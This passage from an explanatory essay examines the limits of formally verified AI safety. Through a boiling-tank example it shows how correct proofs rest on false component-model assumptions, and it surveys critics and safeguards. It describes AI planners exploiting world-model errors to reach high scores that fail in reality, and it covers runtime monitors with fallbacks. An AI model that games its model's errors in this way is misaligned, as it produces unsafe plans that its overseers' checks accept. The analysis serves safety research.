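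Ammann also expects human work to concentrate on specifications and assumptions, because trust will rest on them as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme therefore seeks tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also plans a database in which every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". An equation from a component library would enter such a database as an axiom.

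### A correct proof about a tank that boils dry

Suppose an open steel tank holds 100 kilograms of water above a 10-kilowatt heater. The steel must never exceed 120 °C, because hotter steel would damage the seals. A controller reads the steel's temperature once a minute. It switches the heater on if the reading is below 110 °C and off otherwise.

The world model uses SimpleLiquidWater and gives the water and steel a single temperature. Their heat capacities are 418 and 10 kilojoules per kelvin. The model ignores heat losses, which is cautious because losses could only make the tank cooler. In one minute the heater supplies 600 kilojoules, so the temperature can rise by at most

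$$\frac{600}{418 + 10} \approx 1.4\ \text{kelvins}$$

The proof then goes as follows:

1. The verifier takes the equation for the tank as true in every state.
2. If a reading is 110 °C or more, the heater is off and the temperature cannot rise. If the reading is lower, the temperature can rise by at most 1.4 kelvins before the next one. A tank that starts cold therefore never exceeds 111.4 °C.
3. The verifier checks the fluid model's own limits of −1 and 130 °C. Every temperature in the proof is between them.
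4. The certificate records the equation, the controller and the result, which is 8.6 degrees below the limit. It contains no entry about boiling, because the equation has no variable for steam or for lost water.

Real water in the tank stops warming at 100 °C. The controller therefore gets no reading of 110 °C and leaves the 10-kilowatt heater on, which boils away about 4.4 grams of water per second. After a little over six hours the tank is empty, and the heater warms only the steel, by 60 kelvins per minute. If one reading is just below 110 °C, the steel can reach almost 170 °C before the next reading.

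Every deduction in this proof is correct, but the premise that the tank always has a heat capacity of 428 kilojoules per kelvin is false. A better theorem prover would also accept that premise. Thousands of simulations would not reveal the error, because they would use the same equation. A three-hour trial with the real tank would not reveal it either, because the temperature would stay within the limit.

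### Premises that empty the guarantee

An engineer who learns about boiling could add a premise and prove that if the water stays below 100 °C, the steel stays below 120 °C. This theorem is true but worthless, because the conclusion follows from the premise whatever the controller does. The model gives the steel and the water the same temperature. The theorem holds even for a controller that never switches the heater off, since that controller makes the premise false, and an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true in logic.

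A guarantee is empty if no state satisfies all its premises, and this is harder to recognise when there are many components. Suppose two models depend on the same pressure, but one holds only below 1 bar and the other only above 2 bar. No state satisfies both premises, so any conclusion follows from them, including that the plant is safe. A verifier can catch this by searching for a state that satisfies all the premises. Finding one does not show that the real plant will remain in such states.

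The engineer must also prove the premise to get a useful guarantee. With a set point of 95 °C instead of 110 °C, the model's temperature never exceeds 96.4 °C. If the model is accurate below 100 °C, the real water then never reaches that temperature, by the first-exit argument from the section on connected components. The engineer would need a proof of this kind to meet the domain requirement that Dalrymple and colleagues would add to the specification.

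The repaired proof still has unstated premises. At an altitude of 2,500 metres, water boils at about 92 °C, so the tank would boil dry again. Even at sea level, hot water evaporates from an open tank, so the level would be low after enough days without a refill. The engineer can make a validity range part of the proof only if somebody has thought of the limit and written it down.

### Searches that favour the model's errors

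Suppose an AI planner chooses the set point to store as much heat as possible. The verifier accepts any set point up to 118.6 °C. If the planner chose at random between 60 °C and that limit, about a third of its choices would be above the boiling point. Instead, it picks 118.6 °C every time, because the model counts heat that the water can't hold. An error rate measured on ordinary set points would therefore greatly underestimate how often this planner errs.

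Machine-learning researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) defines it for systems that learn a world model from data and then plan inside it. By its definition, the search finds transitions that the model predicts wrongly, and these lead to high scores that don't carry over to reality. This can happen without any intention to cheat. The automated search for a high-pass filter, described earlier, also produced a circuit whose real behaviour the search's models predicted badly.

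*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is hard to avoid. It calls a pair of models exploitable if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, scores higher than another under the first model but lower under the second. The main theorem applies when the planner can vary its policies continuously and neither model scores all policies equally. Two such models either rank all policies identically or order at least one pair in opposite ways. If one model gives equal scores to two policies that the other distinguishes, the models must therefore disagree on the order of some other pair. The theorem still holds if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies.

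A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Let each step earn a score between 0 and 1, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest tolerable reversal, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any outcome of an action. The safe horizon, in steps, is

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

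With $\varepsilon$ at 1 and $\delta$ at 0.01, $H$ is 11 steps. If the model becomes a hundred times more accurate, $H$ rises only to 101.

This formula is less useful for component models, because most of them predict a single outcome. At the boiling point, the tank model predicts 101.4 °C after a minute, but the real temperature is 100 °C. The model gives a probability of 1 to a temperature the tank doesn't reach, so $\delta$ reaches its maximum of 1, just as it would for an error of 50 degrees. The safe horizon then shrinks to $1 + \varepsilon$ steps. The theorems also cover only systems with a finite number of states, so an engineer would first have to round the temperatures.

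The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner controlled a simulated robot arm moving a cube. One learned world model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. The researchers collected the planner's failures, retrained the world models on them, and then retrained the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with that model and from 66.6 to 84.8 percent with another. They leave open when the planner will start exploiting model errors again. Their remedy also requires failures that engineers can tolerate, which is much harder when the failure is a burnt-out tank than when it is a missed cube.

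*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual scores on the task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright. The paper suggests that the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, which would limit the damage from a wrong prediction. The comparison covers 30 test episodes of this single task.

*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two other methods, MOReL and MOPO, which discourage or penalise plans that enter regions where a learned model is uncertain. An engineer could do the same with a component model only if it came with a validity range, because the tank equation alone doesn't show whether it is less reliable at 118 °C than at 60 °C.

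### Component models written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write large parts of a world model, because the world is too complex for people to model entirely by hand. Reuse already separates a component's author from its user, and if AI writes the component, there may be no author who remembers what it leaves out.

In *ModiGen*, Xiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on writing 126 Modelica components from descriptions. With one attempt per component, 96 percent of GPT-4o's answers loaded without an error, 50 percent had consistent equations and connections, 27 percent ran, and 24 percent also reproduced a reference simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do.

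The last of these checks is more informative than the scores because it shows what counts as success. A component passes if the root-mean-square difference between its output and one reference run is less than 0.0316, whatever the unit. The currents in the earlier resistor models with and without self-heating differ by only about 0.025 amperes, so the model without self-heating would pass as a copy of the other unless one of the two human reviewers objected. Xiang and colleagues do not require a component's limits to be stated.

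In *Text2Model*, Rupprecht, Hounat and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on Modelica code for chemical reactors. Training improved the model's code considerably, but the model handled unfamiliar reactor scenarios less well than GPT-4o. *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a similar workflow for building controls saves 40 to 60 percent of the experts' effort. That also leaves experts less time to notice an effect missing from the generated module.

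More recent work asks the AI to document its assumptions. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), an agent gets the data from four experiments, fits a Modelica model to three of them and reports the model's error on the fourth. It must also list its physical assumptions, including every mechanism it added to the description it received. For synthetic systems, the researchers then test the model on five experiments that no agent has seen. Library components also help prevent some physical errors. For example, the MSL's model of an electric motor uses the same constant for voltage and torque, so it cannot create energy from nothing.

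Requiring the agent to list its assumptions is better than having no list, but the list contains only what the agent recognises as an assumption. Hidden experiments can reveal an unlisted assumption only if they include conditions where it fails. If all nine experiments on the tank stayed below 80 °C, a model that leaves out boiling could pass every one.

In *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose test scenarios for exported simulation models, with a person involved in the process. The scenarios are based on the simulation model's specification and inputs, so testers would have no way to test a tank model at high altitude if it had no input for air pressure.

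### The sceptics

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, August 2024) argues that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most in the near term. Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, which at best roughly approximate the world over a short period. He adds that the worst threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely or measure in enough detail. He also doubts that AI will solve this in time, because modelling is the bottleneck and experts have already spent decades on it.

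Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the on-board software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 percent.

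Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. NERC found mismatches between power plants' reported settings and their models, which supports this worry.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the models needed to prove a DNA sequence harmless are wildly beyond the state of the art. He welcomes AI that writes formally verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

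One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dickson's version of a DNA check requires simulating the whole human body over several years. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose bounding the risk from a given sequence, but they also mention a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that narrower claim requires a list of pathogens and a reliable way to compare sequences, and the proof would not cover any pathogen missing from the list.

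Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 paper, replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. He also argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary life and that engineering models rest on it. Another commenter answered that the approximations between fundamental physics and engineering are local and specific to each application, and that engineers often overbuild so that effects they can't model well have little influence.

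The commenter's description fits component libraries better. The tank model's author made an approximation that does not suit an open tank, but the model does not contradict any law of physics, since water can be liquid at 110 °C in a pressure cooker.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can only be dangerous if it carries out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model. This does not follow, because a safety proof has to cover every path the world might take, whereas a planner needs accurate predictions only along the path it chooses.

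They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But a world model makes explicit only the assumptions somebody writes down. The tank's equation, for example, contains nothing about boiling.

### What each reply covers

Several of the proposed safeguards can protect against assumptions that fail, though each works for a different kind.

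| Safeguard | Assumptions it covers | Assumptions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative error bounds | Those whose effect somebody can bound | Effects that nobody considered when setting the bound |
| Several rival models | Those on which the models differ | Those that all the models share |
| Narrow applications | Those the smaller claim no longer needs | Harm outside the claim |
| Monitor with a fallback | Those whose failure shows in a measurement in time | Sudden failures, and faults in the sensor or the fallback |

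For the tank, allowing for a 10 percent error in the rate of warming raises the calculated maximum temperature from 111.4 to about 111.5 °C. To cover an empty tank, the error bound has to allow the temperature to rise 43 times as fast as the original model predicts. The controller is then safe only with a set point of 60 °C or less. If it reads the temperature every 5 seconds instead of every minute, it can use a set point of up to 115 °C, even with an empty tank. The proof no longer needs a model of boiling, but the engineer still has to think of an empty tank when choosing the bound.

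Rival models help if at least one includes the missing effect. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to use a set of world models, with or without a probability for each. If the policy has to be safe in every model, the verifier needs only one model that includes boiling to reject the 110 °C set point. If that model has a probability of 1 percent, the verifier can still report that the risk of overheating is about 1 percent. But ten models that all use SimpleLiquidWater would all give the same wrong answer.

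Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking during operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and having a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, so that the proof has to cover less time. For the tank, four-hour approvals would be enough, provided that someone refills it before each renewal.

A conservative model can weaken a monitor. The proof for the tank allows any amount of heat loss, so a monitor based on it would raise no alarm if the temperature stayed at 100 °C with the heater on. If the engineer adds the assumption that the tank loses at most 2 kilowatts, the temperature has to rise by at least 1.1 kelvins per minute while the heater is on. The monitor would then detect the boiling within a few minutes, about six hours before the tank ran dry.

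A float switch that cuts the power when the water is low is simpler still. It works whether the water has boiled away, evaporated or leaked out, so the engineer doesn't have to predict the cause. But the float can stick, and a proof that relies on the switch has to include that possibility.

### Demonstrations so far

Published demonstrations of formal verification are much more advanced for software than for composed physical models. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attack. Its tests included a manned helicopter, but the verified parts were software, such as a small operating-system kernel, so the result did not depend on a model of the helicopter's aerodynamics.

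Proofs also exist for physical systems, including the water tank verified with ModelPlex. Dalrymple and colleagues cite hand-built world models for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, where engineers know or can control the surroundings. Most of their own examples outline what a solution would contain. For a self-driving car, the world model would combine models of the vehicle's other parts, the road, the weather and people's behaviour. Experts would write some of these models, and others would be learned from data.

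Ammann's 2026 thesis reports no proof about an AI system that relies on a world model assembled from a library of physical components. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists possible demonstrations, including energy grid balancing, secure software, supply chains and clinical trials. A grid demonstration would have to deal with the limits of its component models, because many existing models of solar and wind plants fail to predict real disturbances.
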